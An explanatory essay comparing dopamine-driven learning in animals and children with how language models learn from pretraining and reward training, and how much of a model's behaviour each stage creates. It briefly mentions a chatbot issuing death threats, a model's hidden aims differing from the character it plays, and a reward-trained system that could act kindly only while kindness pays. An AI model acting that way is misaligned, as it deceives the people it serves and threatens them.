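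After an average of about 30 hours of this, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep drop, covered by glass, on the other. Each kitten stepped down 12 times. All ten kittens that had walked chose the shallow side every time. The kittens in the gondola chose it only slightly more than half the time, as if they couldn't see the depth or couldn't use what they saw. They also didn't stretch out their paws when they were lowered towards a surface.

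A base model is in some ways like the kitten in the gondola. Its training text covers the consequences of other people's actions in vast detail but not the consequences of its own, and reinforcement fine-tuning is usually the first stage at which its own actions affect what it receives. The comparison has weak points, however. Held and Hein varied which kitten caused the movement, not which received a reward, so their experiment supports the claim that acting shapes learning and only indirectly the claim that wanting does. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, which suggests that attention may be what matters. The gondola kittens also recovered after two days of running free in a lit room, so if a language model is like them, starting to act late may do it very little harm.

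### Learning without dopamine

To test whether a brain needs dopamine while it learns, researchers can take the dopamine away and supply it later. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington breeds mice whose dopamine neurons lack a working version of an enzyme needed to make dopamine. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, report that these mice are normal at birth, gradually stop moving and eating, and starve to death at three weeks, even with tasty food in front of them. A daily injection of L-dopa, which the neurons can turn into dopamine, keeps them alive, and each dose lets them move and eat for a few hours. Between doses, researchers can study the same animal with almost no dopamine.

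In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) used a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Mice without dopamine barely move, so they can't show what they know. The researchers therefore gave some of the mice caffeine, which makes them walk and eat through a mechanism that doesn't involve dopamine.

The mice on caffeine chose an arm at random. When they happened to enter the one with the food, they ate all of it, though they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-dopa. When the researchers then gave them L-dopa, they preferred the arm with the food on the first day of testing, so they must have learned where it was while they were on caffeine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary published with the study, concludes that an animal needs dopamine to want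 a reward enough to go and get it, but not to learn about the reward or enjoy it.

Of the animal experiments, this one comes closest to the order in which a language model learns. The mouse learned without dopamine and used what it had learned once dopamine was available. But L-dopa changed the mouse's choices on the first day, before it had much chance to learn anything new. Dopamine seems to have acted immediately here, by making the mouse pursue rewards using what it already knew. Reinforcement fine-tuning, by contrast, changes a model's parameters over many updates, which is closer to teaching.

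The daily doses that kept the mice alive also gave their brains dopamine for some hours each day. A dose given after a session might even have helped consolidate a memory from a few hours earlier, so the experiment can't show that a brain could learn without ever having had dopamine.

The same laboratory then got a different result with levers. In the main experiment of *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006), ten dopamine-deficient mice first learned, on L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers produced a food pellet. The researchers then changed the rule so that only the lever under a blinking light gave food, while the other caused a 20-second wait. For 12 days, five mice practised on L-dopa and five on caffeine. Only the mice on L-dopa learned to prefer the lit lever.

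To find out whether the caffeine group had learned the rule without showing it, as in the maze, the team gave all the mice L-dopa for another 12 days. If the caffeine group had already learned the rule, it should have preferred the lit lever from the first day, but it improved gradually. It improved faster than the L-dopa group had at the start, so it may have learned something earlier, but the team concluded that the mice needed dopamine to learn this task.

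One explanation is that some kinds of reward learning depend on dopamine more than others. A mouse could learn where food is through predictive learning, by storing a fact about a place. Learning which lever to press means connecting an action with its result, which most theories assign to dopamine in the striatum. Robinson and colleagues also consider simpler explanations. The mice on L-dopa went to the food within about five seconds of pressing, but the mice on caffeine wandered around the box first, so the gap between the press and the pellet may have been too long for them to connect the two. The mice on caffeine may also have cared too little about the food. With five mice in each group, the experiment can't decide between these explanations.

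Restoring dopamine later did fix the problem, however. In a separate test, 12 dopamine-deficient mice on L-dopa learned the lever task as well as 12 ordinary mice, so growing up with very little dopamine had not left them unable to learn it. The researchers also used a virus to restore dopamine mainly in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, in 13 mice. These mice learned about as well as 11 ordinary ones. When the researchers required more presses for food, seven of them worked as hard as the ordinary mice, even when six pellets took 300 presses.

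### Children who receive dopamine late

A rare genetic disease produces a similar situation in children. People with severe AADC deficiency lack a working version of the enzyme that turns L-dopa into dopamine, so L-dopa alone does little for them. The enzyme also makes serotonin, another chemical messenger. According to UCSF's (2021) report on a gene therapy trial, the patients' brains are wired normally apart from the missing dopamine. Before treatment, two of the seven children in the trial had partial head control, one could reach or grasp, and none could sit alone. Six were irritable.

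Other trials tested a treatment called eladocagene exuparvovec, in which a surgeon delivers a virus carrying a working copy of the gene into the putamen, a part of the striatum. Tai, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term efficacy and safety of eladocagene exuparvovec in patients with AADC deficiency*, combined three of these trials, with 26 children who were between 1.7 and 8.5 years old when they had the operation. Average scores rose on every test, with the number of children in brackets:

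| Test | Before | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement (PDMS-2) | 10.4 (25) | 80.5 (25) | 114.5 (22) | 116.1 (11) |
| Thinking (Bayley-III) | 11.2 (18) | 23.2 (18) | 27.3 (16) | 27.8 (6) |
| Language (Bayley-III) | 17.2 (18) | 24.6 (18) | 26.9 (16) | 27.9 (6) |

A healthy three-year-old may score 400 on the movement test and 70 on the language test, so most of the children were still far behind. One girl, who had the operation at age 1.7, did much better. She could talk 3.4 years later and reached a language score of 60 at age five.

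Younger children gained more. When Tai and colleagues tested the possible predictors of movement scores together, including the dose and the level of a dopamine by-product before treatment, only age at treatment was clearly related to the result. *Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy, and Safety of Intraputaminal Eladocagene Exuparvovec Administered to Pediatric Patients* (Curry, Pearl and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of 13 children aged 16 months to almost 11 years. After 48 weeks, their average combined score for thinking and language had risen from 29.5 to 47.1. The two youngest, both under two when treated, seemed to improve fastest, and both could walk backwards by the end. In both studies, the by-product of dopamine rose in the fluid around the brain and the by-product of serotonin did not change significantly, so dopamine is the likely cause of the gains.

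The age effect could mean that some of dopamine's effects depend on a limited period early in life. But older children have also spent more years unable to move and, in most cases, seriously underweight, which could hold back development on its own. The children's brains also seem to have adapted to the lack of dopamine. Of the 26 children in the combined trials, 24 had involuntary movements after the treatment, mostly in the first three months. Tai and colleagues think the dopamine receptors had become oversensitive. The movements tended to be worse and last longer in children over five, and nearly all stopped within ten months.

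These results are hard to interpret mainly because dopamine also controls movement. A child who takes a test of thinking or language has to look, reach, point or speak, so a child who can't hold up her head will score badly whatever she knows. *Clinically meaningful improvements after gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* analysed 30 treated children and found that movement scores correlated strongly with scores for thinking and language. Some of the jump in the first year may therefore reflect knowledge the children already had and could now show, as with the mice in the maze. A test based only on where a child looks would help, but all 13 children in the newer trial had a history of attacks in which the eyes roll upwards and stay there.

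None of these trials had an untreated comparison group, so some of the progress in thinking and language might have come with age. This is less of a concern for movement, because children with the severe form of the disease normally never learn to sit or walk.

Dopamine would change what a child learns even if it only made movement possible, because a child who can turn her head and crawl can choose what she sees, like the kitten in the harness. The treatment restores reward signals and movement together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributes to later learning.

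A base model writes fluently before it has received any reward, so if it does badly on a test, the reason isn't that it was unable to act. Dopamine-deficient mice and children are therefore a poor guide to what a base model lacks, because they lose the ability to start acting at all.

### Reward during pretraining

Some researchers have started to bring reward-like signals into earlier stages of training, which weakens the contrast between the two timelines. In 2023 Tomek Korbak and colleagues used a reward model to score pretraining text sentence by sentence. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trained small models to predict all the marked text. Asking the trained models for new text after the "good" marker cut the rate of unwanted output, such as offensive language, by up to a factor of ten. The training was still prediction, however, because the score was part of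 the text the model read and did not strengthen anything the model had done.

In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators published in 2025, the model reads part of a document, writes out some reasoning and then guesses the next token. It gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the document and 0 if it doesn't. In effect, this turns ordinary text into verifiable-reward problems, with the next token as the answer.

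Nvidia researchers proposed a smoother version in the same year, called RLP. Here, too, the model writes a short thought before it continues with a document. Its reward is

log p(next text | earlier text and thought) − log p(next text | earlier text)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the words that actually follow. If a thought raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is about 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is about −0.69. The second term works like a baseline, because the model earns a reward only for predicting better than it would have done without thinking. The Nvidia team reported that RLP raised a small model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests by 17 per cent.

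Despite the names, both teams began with models that had already been trained. The Microsoft team started from one that had finished pretraining and had also learned to reason from another model's examples. The Nvidia team used one base model and one that was partway through pretraining. A network with random parameters would produce gibberish for its thoughts, leaving nothing useful to reward. A newborn doesn't face this obstacle because it is born with behaviour that reward can shape, such as the sucking in DeCasper and Fifer's study.

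These methods also reward something quite different from what a brain does. A thought scores well if it helps to predict the document, whatever the subject, and the developers still choose the documents. Reward comes earlier in training, but it doesn't give the model a preference for some subjects over others, in the way that a baby prefers to look at faces.

### What the model already knows

The brain's innate rewards must connect to concepts that it learns only later. In Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hard-wired circuits that produce shame have no built-in representation of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular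 innate reaction from cortical activity. Learning preserves the connections from neurons that help with the prediction and weakens the others.

Marblestone uses laughter as an example. A baby laughs at tickling or peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with overall safety. As the cortex learns about more complicated situations, the assessor for laughter learns which ones trigger the same reaction, and the child eventually laughs at an awkward remark. Nobody has confirmed that these assessors exist, but any theory of how people come to care about abstract things has to explain how an innate signal becomes attached to a concept that forms years later.

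For a language model, the order is reversed. Suppose a pretraining document tells of a pupil who copies a neighbour's answers and then lies to the teacher. A model will predict the next line better if it keeps track of what the teacher knows, what an exam is for and why the pupil would hide the truth. The pretraining text also includes marking schemes, trial transcripts and textbooks on reinforcement learning. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the internal activity of base Llama 2 models differed consistently between true and false statements on simple subjects. Telling true from false is only one part of honesty, but the models had it without any reward training.

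A pretrained language model has concepts of honesty, exams and rewards before it receives its first reward, and reward training can make use of them. When a program marks the model's answer as correct, the update can strengthen whatever the model relied on to write it, which might include its ideas about tests and the people who set them. In this respect, the model is more like an adult in a new job, who already knows what a bonus is, than like a two-day-old who sucks to hear her mother's voice and has none of these concepts. Unlike the model's concepts, though, the adult's formed during decades of being rewarded.

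## Does learning to predict people make a system act like them?

A pretrained model can recognise an exam and, if a story calls for it, write a nervous pupil's excuses or an examiner's stern letter, without ever having been rewarded for writing either. People don't learn this way. Someone who has watched tennis for years can often tell where a serve will land and still be unable to hit one. Byrnes bases his main objection to the brain comparison on this difference.

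### How a prediction becomes an action

Suppose the next token in a pretraining document is "sorry". The update makes the model more likely to predict "sorry" in that context, and therefore more likely to write it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

The mathematics is less mysterious than the phrase. In its simplest form, the pretraining update for one token is

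change in θ = α × ∇ log π(next token | earlier text)

The gradient for next-token prediction is the policy gradient from reinforcement fine-tuning with the advantage A fixed at 1 and a token that a person wrote in place of one that the model chose. Every token in every document therefore trains the model as if the model had written it and earned a good score. After training, the software picks the next token from the model's predicted probabilities, so the same probabilities are both its prediction and its policy.

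A person listening to a speaker may also predict the next word. To say it, however, the listener's brain has to send commands to the muscles of the tongue, lips, larynx and chest, and the predicted sound doesn't contain those commands. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate the sound into the commands. He points to an exercise by Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a film frame and ask what actions the people in it are performing. A viewer who sees the whole image still has to infer the actions.

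People do copy each other. Byrnes argues that they do so when they want to, consciously or not, and that the wanting always comes from reward in the end. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. You see the same behavior in both cases, so seeing it can't be the only cause of what you do.

Byrnes's other example is Ahmed, a man standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds him standing there. This makes the observer want to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also react to Ahmed socially, by pitying him or wanting to fit in with him. Byrnes attributes that reaction to social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks a learner without them would treat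 Ahmed as one more fact about the world.

If its training text is full of people joining queues for ice cream, a base model will write about doing the same, in the first person if the context calls for it. It needs neither a liking for ice cream nor social drives to do this. Byrnes adds that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", since they underlie the behaviour the model learns to reproduce.

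If he is right, pretraining can give a language model human-like motives without any reward, so the principle that every want traces back to reward could hold for people but not for models. Anyone who infers from the brain that a model's motives must come from its reward training overlooks pretraining. How much reward training then adds is a separate question.

### Whose motives does a base model pick up?

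A base model learns to continue documents, which is different from learning to act like a person. The base Llama model that went from the president to the governor of Florida was continuing the text as if it were a list of officeholders. Byrnes notes that much of the training text is fiction or raw data, and that a model may not carry its habits into new situations as a human would. He cites the death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

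In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) imagine a person whose only sense is overhearing conversations, and who is switched every few minutes, without warning, to different speakers in a different year. If this listener hears a woman draw her sword and shout "Heretics must die!", the next line could come from a history, a fantasy novel or somebody playing a video game, and a good predictor has to keep all these possibilities open.

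Motives in a base model should be equally changeable. In a story about a miser, the model has him refuse a loan, even if he gets several chances to give in. In a letter from a generous aunt, it has her send the money. Each tendency can be strong and consistent as long as the text supports it, but neither carries over to the next document. It is therefore easier to attribute a learned motivation to the character than to the model.

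Language models show the same lack of separation between predicting and acting when they invent facts. A person asked for a book on an obscure subject can imagine a plausible title and still admit to not knowing one, whereas a base model that predicts a plausible title writes it down. Post-training can teach a model to say it doesn't know, but developers have to add that behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is more pessimistic than Byrnes, argued in 2023 that language models are predictors, not imitators. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, so predicting it well can take more knowledge of the world than writing it did. Yudkowsky often describes a chatbot as an actress behind a mask, whose own aims may differ from those of the character she plays. Byrnes replies that this treats the model's prediction like human prediction, in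 which we expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. Yudkowsky is right that a system can become better than any one author at predicting text, but it doesn't follow that the system has aims of its own. Nothing in the pretraining update requires a separate decision about what to write.

Byrnes concludes that a model trained to continue ordinary text will mostly stay kind when circumstances change, because people in such text are seldom kind as part of a scheme. He doesn't extend this conclusion to AI that learns mainly from reward. A system with no social drives could learn that kindness gets results and drop it once it stopped working.

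### Does the brain move by predicting?

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, contradicts Byrnes's division between predicting and acting. In this theory, the brain has one aim, to reduce the gap between the sensations it predicts and those it receives. It can do this by changing its prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body to change the sensation.

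Suppose your arm is lying on a table and you decide to raise it. On this theory, the brain predicts the sensations a raised arm would produce in your muscles and joints. Your arm is still at rest, so the actual signals don't match the prediction. According to Vance's *Action Prevents Error*, reflexes at the edge of the motor system then contract the muscles until this error disappears, so the prediction serves as a command. If this is how brains work, a language model that acts by predicting is less strange than Byrnes suggests.

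Vance, a philosopher who accepts that the brain works by reducing prediction error, finds several problems in this account of action and proposes a different one. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, which is about the wider theory that includes active inference, Byrnes endorses the predictive account of the cortex but rejects its extension to everything else the brain does. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* examines his criticisms and concludes that none is both valid and strong.

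Byrnes's argument about imitation can hold even if Friston is right about movement. In Friston's account, the predictions that move the body are about its own muscles and joints. Listening to a Portuguese speaker teaches you to predict Portuguese sounds, but not how your tongue would feel while making them. To speak, you would still need a way to translate the sounds into those sensations. A base model doesn't need this translation because it reads and writes in the same tokens.

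In active inference, a goal is a probability distribution over future observations, as a contributor to the forum discussion *I don’t get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you* explains. A hungry animal expects to observe itself being fed, and acts to make that happen. But an animal that has mostly gone hungry, and learned accurately from experience, should expect more hunger. The expectation of being fed must therefore come from another source, such as evolution. That source plays much the same role as reward in Byrnes's account, so watching the world is still not enough to make an animal want something.

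Kulveit and his co-authors apply the theory directly to language models and see the difference between a model and an animal as one of degree. A model's output affects the world because people publish it on web pages and carry out the plans it contains. But the model mostly lacks a fast loop that brings these effects back to it. When they wrote, a new generation of a model appeared about once a year, and its training included little information about the effects of the previous one. They expected developers to tighten the loop, for instance by training on conversations with users or by updating a model continuously while people use it.

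They predict that a model in a tight loop would learn to change the world to fit its predictions, without any reward. This would be a source of motivation missing from Byrnes's accounts of both people and models. Their argument is theoretical, and it seems that ordinary pretraining doesn't let this tendency develop. The documents already exist when the model reads them, so it can reduce its penalty only by predicting better. Making the world more predictable would help a model only if its actions influenced the text it later trained on.

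### Do people copy automatically?

A more direct test of Byrnes's claim about people is whether they sometimes imitate without wanting to. If they do, observation can turn into behaviour in a brain too.

The most dramatic evidence came from a 1977 study in which Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths, pushed out their lips or moved their fingers. A baby of that age has probably never seen its own face, so to copy a facial movement it would need an inborn link between the sight of someone else's face and the muscles of its own. Byrnes says this kind of translation is missing.

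Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested the claim on a much larger scale in 2016. They showed 106 babies nine gestures and two displays of objects at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The babies were as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different display as after seeing the gesture itself. Putting out the tongue, for example, seems to be a common response to anything interesting. Meltzoff and others have criticised the methods and argue that the same data do show babies copying the tongue gesture. In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and colleagues combined 26 articles and found a positive average effect. Its size depended on which researchers had done the work, so these findings are weak support for a claim about how brains learn.

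Older children do copy, sometimes too much. In a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult took a reward out of a box after first poking a stick into a hole at the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent and the poking was visibly useless, young chimpanzees mostly left it out, but children of three and four kept doing it. Derek Lyons and colleagues later found that children kept copying pointless steps even after an experimenter told them to leave out anything unnecessary.

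How often children copy an adult's pointless steps depends on who is present, even though the copying looks automatic. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) let children watch two adults open the same box, one with pointless steps and one without. The children copied the pointless steps more often when the adult who had used them then gave them the box. Children would do this if they wanted to please that adult or to follow what looked like that adult's rules. If their movements followed automatically from what they had seen, they would copy the pointless steps equally often whichever adult gave them the box.

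The evidence for an automatic effect in adults is better, though the effect is small. People told to lift one finger are slower when they watch a hand lifting a different finger. Seeing a movement apparently prepares the observer to make the same movement. In 2007 Caroline Catmur and colleagues weakened the case that this link is innate. They trained people to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, watching an index finger move produced more activity in the observer's little-finger muscle.

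So Byrnes goes too far if he means that the brain has no route from seeing an action to doing it. But that route seems to come largely from experience of moving and watching at the same time, and in these experiments it had only a slight effect on the muscles. Someone who watches a stranger scratch an ear may feel a slight urge to do the same, whereas a base model trained on a description of the stranger learns to write the whole scene.

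### A bird that memorises first and practises later

The zebra finch, a small Australian songbird, learns in an order that resembles a language model's. A young male hears an adult male, usually his father, sing and typically memorises the song by 35 days of age. Jesse Goldberg, a neuroscientist at Cornell University, told Vice in *The Neurochemical Feedback Loop That Keeps Birds in Tune* that a bird then put alone in a cage will babble and sing for three months until it produces an imitation. The song settles at around 90 days of age.

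At five weeks the bird has memorised the song but can't yet sing it properly. It needs weeks of practice, and it has to hear itself, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017). Nobody feeds it for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* describes the bird, in reinforcement learning terms, as having to construct its own reward function, a representation of good singing against which it can judge each attempt.

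Dopamine seems to carry the result of that judgement. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues needed to control how well a bird thought it was singing. A computer recognised one syllable of the song as the bird sang it and, at random about 44 per cent of the time, played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, so that some of the syllables sounded wrong to the bird.

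The team recorded 125 neurons in the midbrains of 26 birds, and 17 of the neurons responded to the errors. These fired about 75 per cent less after a distorted syllable and about 77 per cent more when a distortion could have come but didn't. The team could confirm that 14 neurons sent signals to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that deals with song, and 13 of those responded in this way.

In ten birds, the team distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the classic formula for reward prediction error implies that the bird should expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second.

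| Share of renditions distorted | Predicted error, clean syllable | Change in firing | Predicted error, distorted syllable | Change in firing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | +0.49 | +67% | −0.51 | −59% |
| 20% | +0.20 | +22% | −0.80 | −63% |

The increases match the forecast well, since a clean syllable is a bigger surprise when the bird usually hears it go wrong. The decreases hardly differ, perhaps because dopamine neurons have less range to signal negative errors.

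The researchers also played the bird clean and distorted recordings of its own song when it wasn't singing. The same neurons responded no differently to the two versions. The dopamine response therefore depends on whether the bird's own attempt has succeeded, not simply on hearing a correct song.

These birds were adults that already knew their song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males from 61 to 100 days of age and measured dopamine in Area X with an optical sensor. They took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition of 25 syllables, and used them to calculate how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version compared with the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next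 several hundred renditions, the song also tended to shift in the direction that had come with more dopamine.

The measure has a weakness, because it defines good singing by the song the bird ended up with. If dopamine pushed the song in an arbitrary direction, renditions in that direction would also be closer to the final version. Kasdin and colleagues partly address this by showing that, while a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with the feature came with more dopamine. They say that proving cause will require switching dopamine on or off during development. The journal later published an *Author correction* because a file conversion had clipped 15.9 per cent of the audio data. The team redid the analyses and says the conclusions stand, though some details of the original figures may have changed.

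Other experiments support a causal role. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) describes a parallel study of young finches practising at will in soundproof rooms, which also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each attempt and that young birds needed dopamine signalling in the basal ganglia to learn their song. *A synaptic locus of song learning* (Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues, 2026) traced the learning to particular connections from cortex to basal ganglia, and briefly sped it up by increasing activity on the receiving side. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026), a preprint, reports that when light was used to block dopamine signals just as adult birds began to sing, their song deteriorated gradually and severely.

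Even the drive to practise seems to depend on dopamine. When researchers turn off the lights or physically prevent finches from singing for a while, the birds start sooner and sing more once they can. *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* reports that dopamine, acting through one type of receptor, regulates this drive.

The finch thus closely fits Byrnes's account of brains. It observes and remembers, but it then needs a desire to sing and a reward signal to turn the memory into a performance, with the memory serving as the standard for judging its attempts. A base model can produce what it has learned from others without this further step. The closest AI counterpart to the finch is Reinforcement Pre-Training, but there the model could already write fluently before it earned any reward for matching a document.

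Song learning doesn't divide cleanly into prediction first and reward later, however. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behavior*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) note that young finches copy adults they interact with but not songs they only overhear. They found that a live tutor triggers dopamine release in a song region of the pupil's cortex. When they blocked this signal during lessons, the pupils didn't copy the song. Dopamine therefore affects which song the bird stores, weeks before it signals how well the bird itself is singing.

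The finch also complicates the principle that every want traces back to reward. Its brain makes a good match rewarding, but the song it tries to match comes from another bird. A finch with the same reward system but a different tutor would spend its youth working towards a different song. Human ambitions may have a similar origin, with innate drives making it rewarding to resemble admired people, who supply most of what the ambitions are about. On that view, people and language models both take much of what they pursue from others, but a person does so selectively, through reward, while a base model absorbs it from whatever text its developers provide.

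## How much of a model's behaviour does reward training create?

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write as many different characters, such as a miser or a generous aunt. Reward might only change how often each character appears, or it might produce behaviour found nowhere in the training text. This matters for the comparison with the brain, because a theory of how reward builds new desires would explain little about a model if all its desires came from the training text.

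### How far can reward move a probability?

Where developers penalise drift from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer y before and after training, r(y) is its reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the new model's answers.

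Suppose a good answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the good answer has a weight of 0.148 and all the other answers together have a weight of 0.999. The good answer's new probability is 0.148 / 1.147, or about 13 per cent. Raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the average reward. At 13 per cent the average reward is 0.13 and the penalty is 0.10. At 50 per cent the average reward would be 0.50 but the penalty would be 0.55, so the model would score lower than if it had not changed.

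The result depends heavily on the starting probability and on β:

| Starting probability | Ideal result, β = 0.2 | Ideal result, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. If two answers both earn a reward of 1, and one was three times as probable as the other before training, it is still three times as probable afterwards.

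Reward cannot change the probability of an answer if that probability is exactly zero. Language models hardly ever assign a probability of zero, but very unlikely answers face a similar barrier because training rarely samples them. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001, a group of eight answers in GRPO has only a 0.8 per cent chance of containing it, and the model learns nothing from a group without a success. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion will not turn up in any realistic amount of training.

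Many developers leave the penalty out of verifiable-reward training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dropped it from their training runs to avoid holding back learning. When they put it back with a weight of 0.001, the model did about as well on its first attempt at a problem but much worse when it had 128 attempts. At that weight the ideal multiplier for a correct answer is exp(1000), a number with more than 400 digits, so the formula sets no practical ceiling. Training is then limited only by what the model happens to try and when its developers stop.

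### Counting in bits

Byrnes uses a made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2* to argue that pretraining creates nearly all of a model's behaviour. A prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and he guesses how probable a correct answer is after each stage of training. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each one doubles that probability, where each doubling is one bit.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits gained |
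| --- | --- | --- |
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| After verifiable-reward training | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes 156 of about 164 bits, or 95 per cent. Byrnes puts the share at 99 per cent, which is looser than the figure his own numbers give. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he put reward training at about ten bits and pretraining at hundreds or thousands. Pretraining's share would then be 91 per cent at 100 bits and 99 per cent at 1,000.

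Pretraining's share also depends on the length of the answer. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives any particular ten-token answer a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. A 500-token proof would start out far less probable, so that share would rise towards 100 per cent even though reward training would have done as much as before.

A bigger problem with using bits to measure motivation is that nearly all of pretraining's 156 bits go on spelling, grammar and mathematics, which a careful mathematician and a bluffer trying to impress both need. Suppose a base model writes as the careful mathematician once in 1,000 times. Raising that to 999 in 1,000 takes only ten bits, so reward training could contribute a few per cent of the bits and still determine which character the model writes as. Byrnes's count supports his claim that most of a model's skill comes from human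 text, but it doesn't show that its motives come from the text in the same proportion.

### Evidence that reward selects

Byrnes cites three experimental papers to support his view. Each compares a model before and after reward training to find out how much of the improved behaviour the earlier model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. With k = 1 this measures ordinary performance. With k = 256 it comes closer to measuring everything the model is able to do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and then tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

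| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on the first attempt more than quadrupled on the training problems, while the number of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. The same thing happened with other models and tasks. Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a version trained with rewards solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model solved all but one of those.

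More attempts make lucky guesses more likely. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly in an easier set of school problems, and for five of the six competition problems the researchers could judge. Guessing can't explain the coding results either, because a program has to pass every test.

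The study also shows that reward training can remove abilities. After training, there were more problems that the model never solved. If training removes rare ways of solving problems, it may also remove rare ways of behaving, so the model's character after post-training would depend partly on which behaviours were removed.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement without training. Their method favours answers that are already probable under the base model, and it never checks whether an answer is correct. It raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The program cannot calculate this directly for every possible answer, so it uses an approximation. It writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and usually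 keeps the more probable of the two versions. It repeats the rewriting ten times for each stretch.

Most of the improvement that reward training brought to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in mathematics was available from the base model's own probabilities. On 500 competition problems, the base model scored 49.6 per cent, the sampling method 74.8 per cent and a version trained with GRPO 78.5 per cent. On coding problems, which the GRPO model had not trained on, sampling scored 57.3 per cent and the GRPO model 53.7 per cent. The comparison is less informative for Phi-3.5-mini, because GRPO barely improved its mathematics and made its coding worse. Sampling also generates almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

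Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine base models with versions that work through a problem at length before answering. Four of these versions had learned to do so from rewards, four from examples written by a stronger model, and one from both. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. For each type, they then looked for a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the model take that kind of step when they added it.

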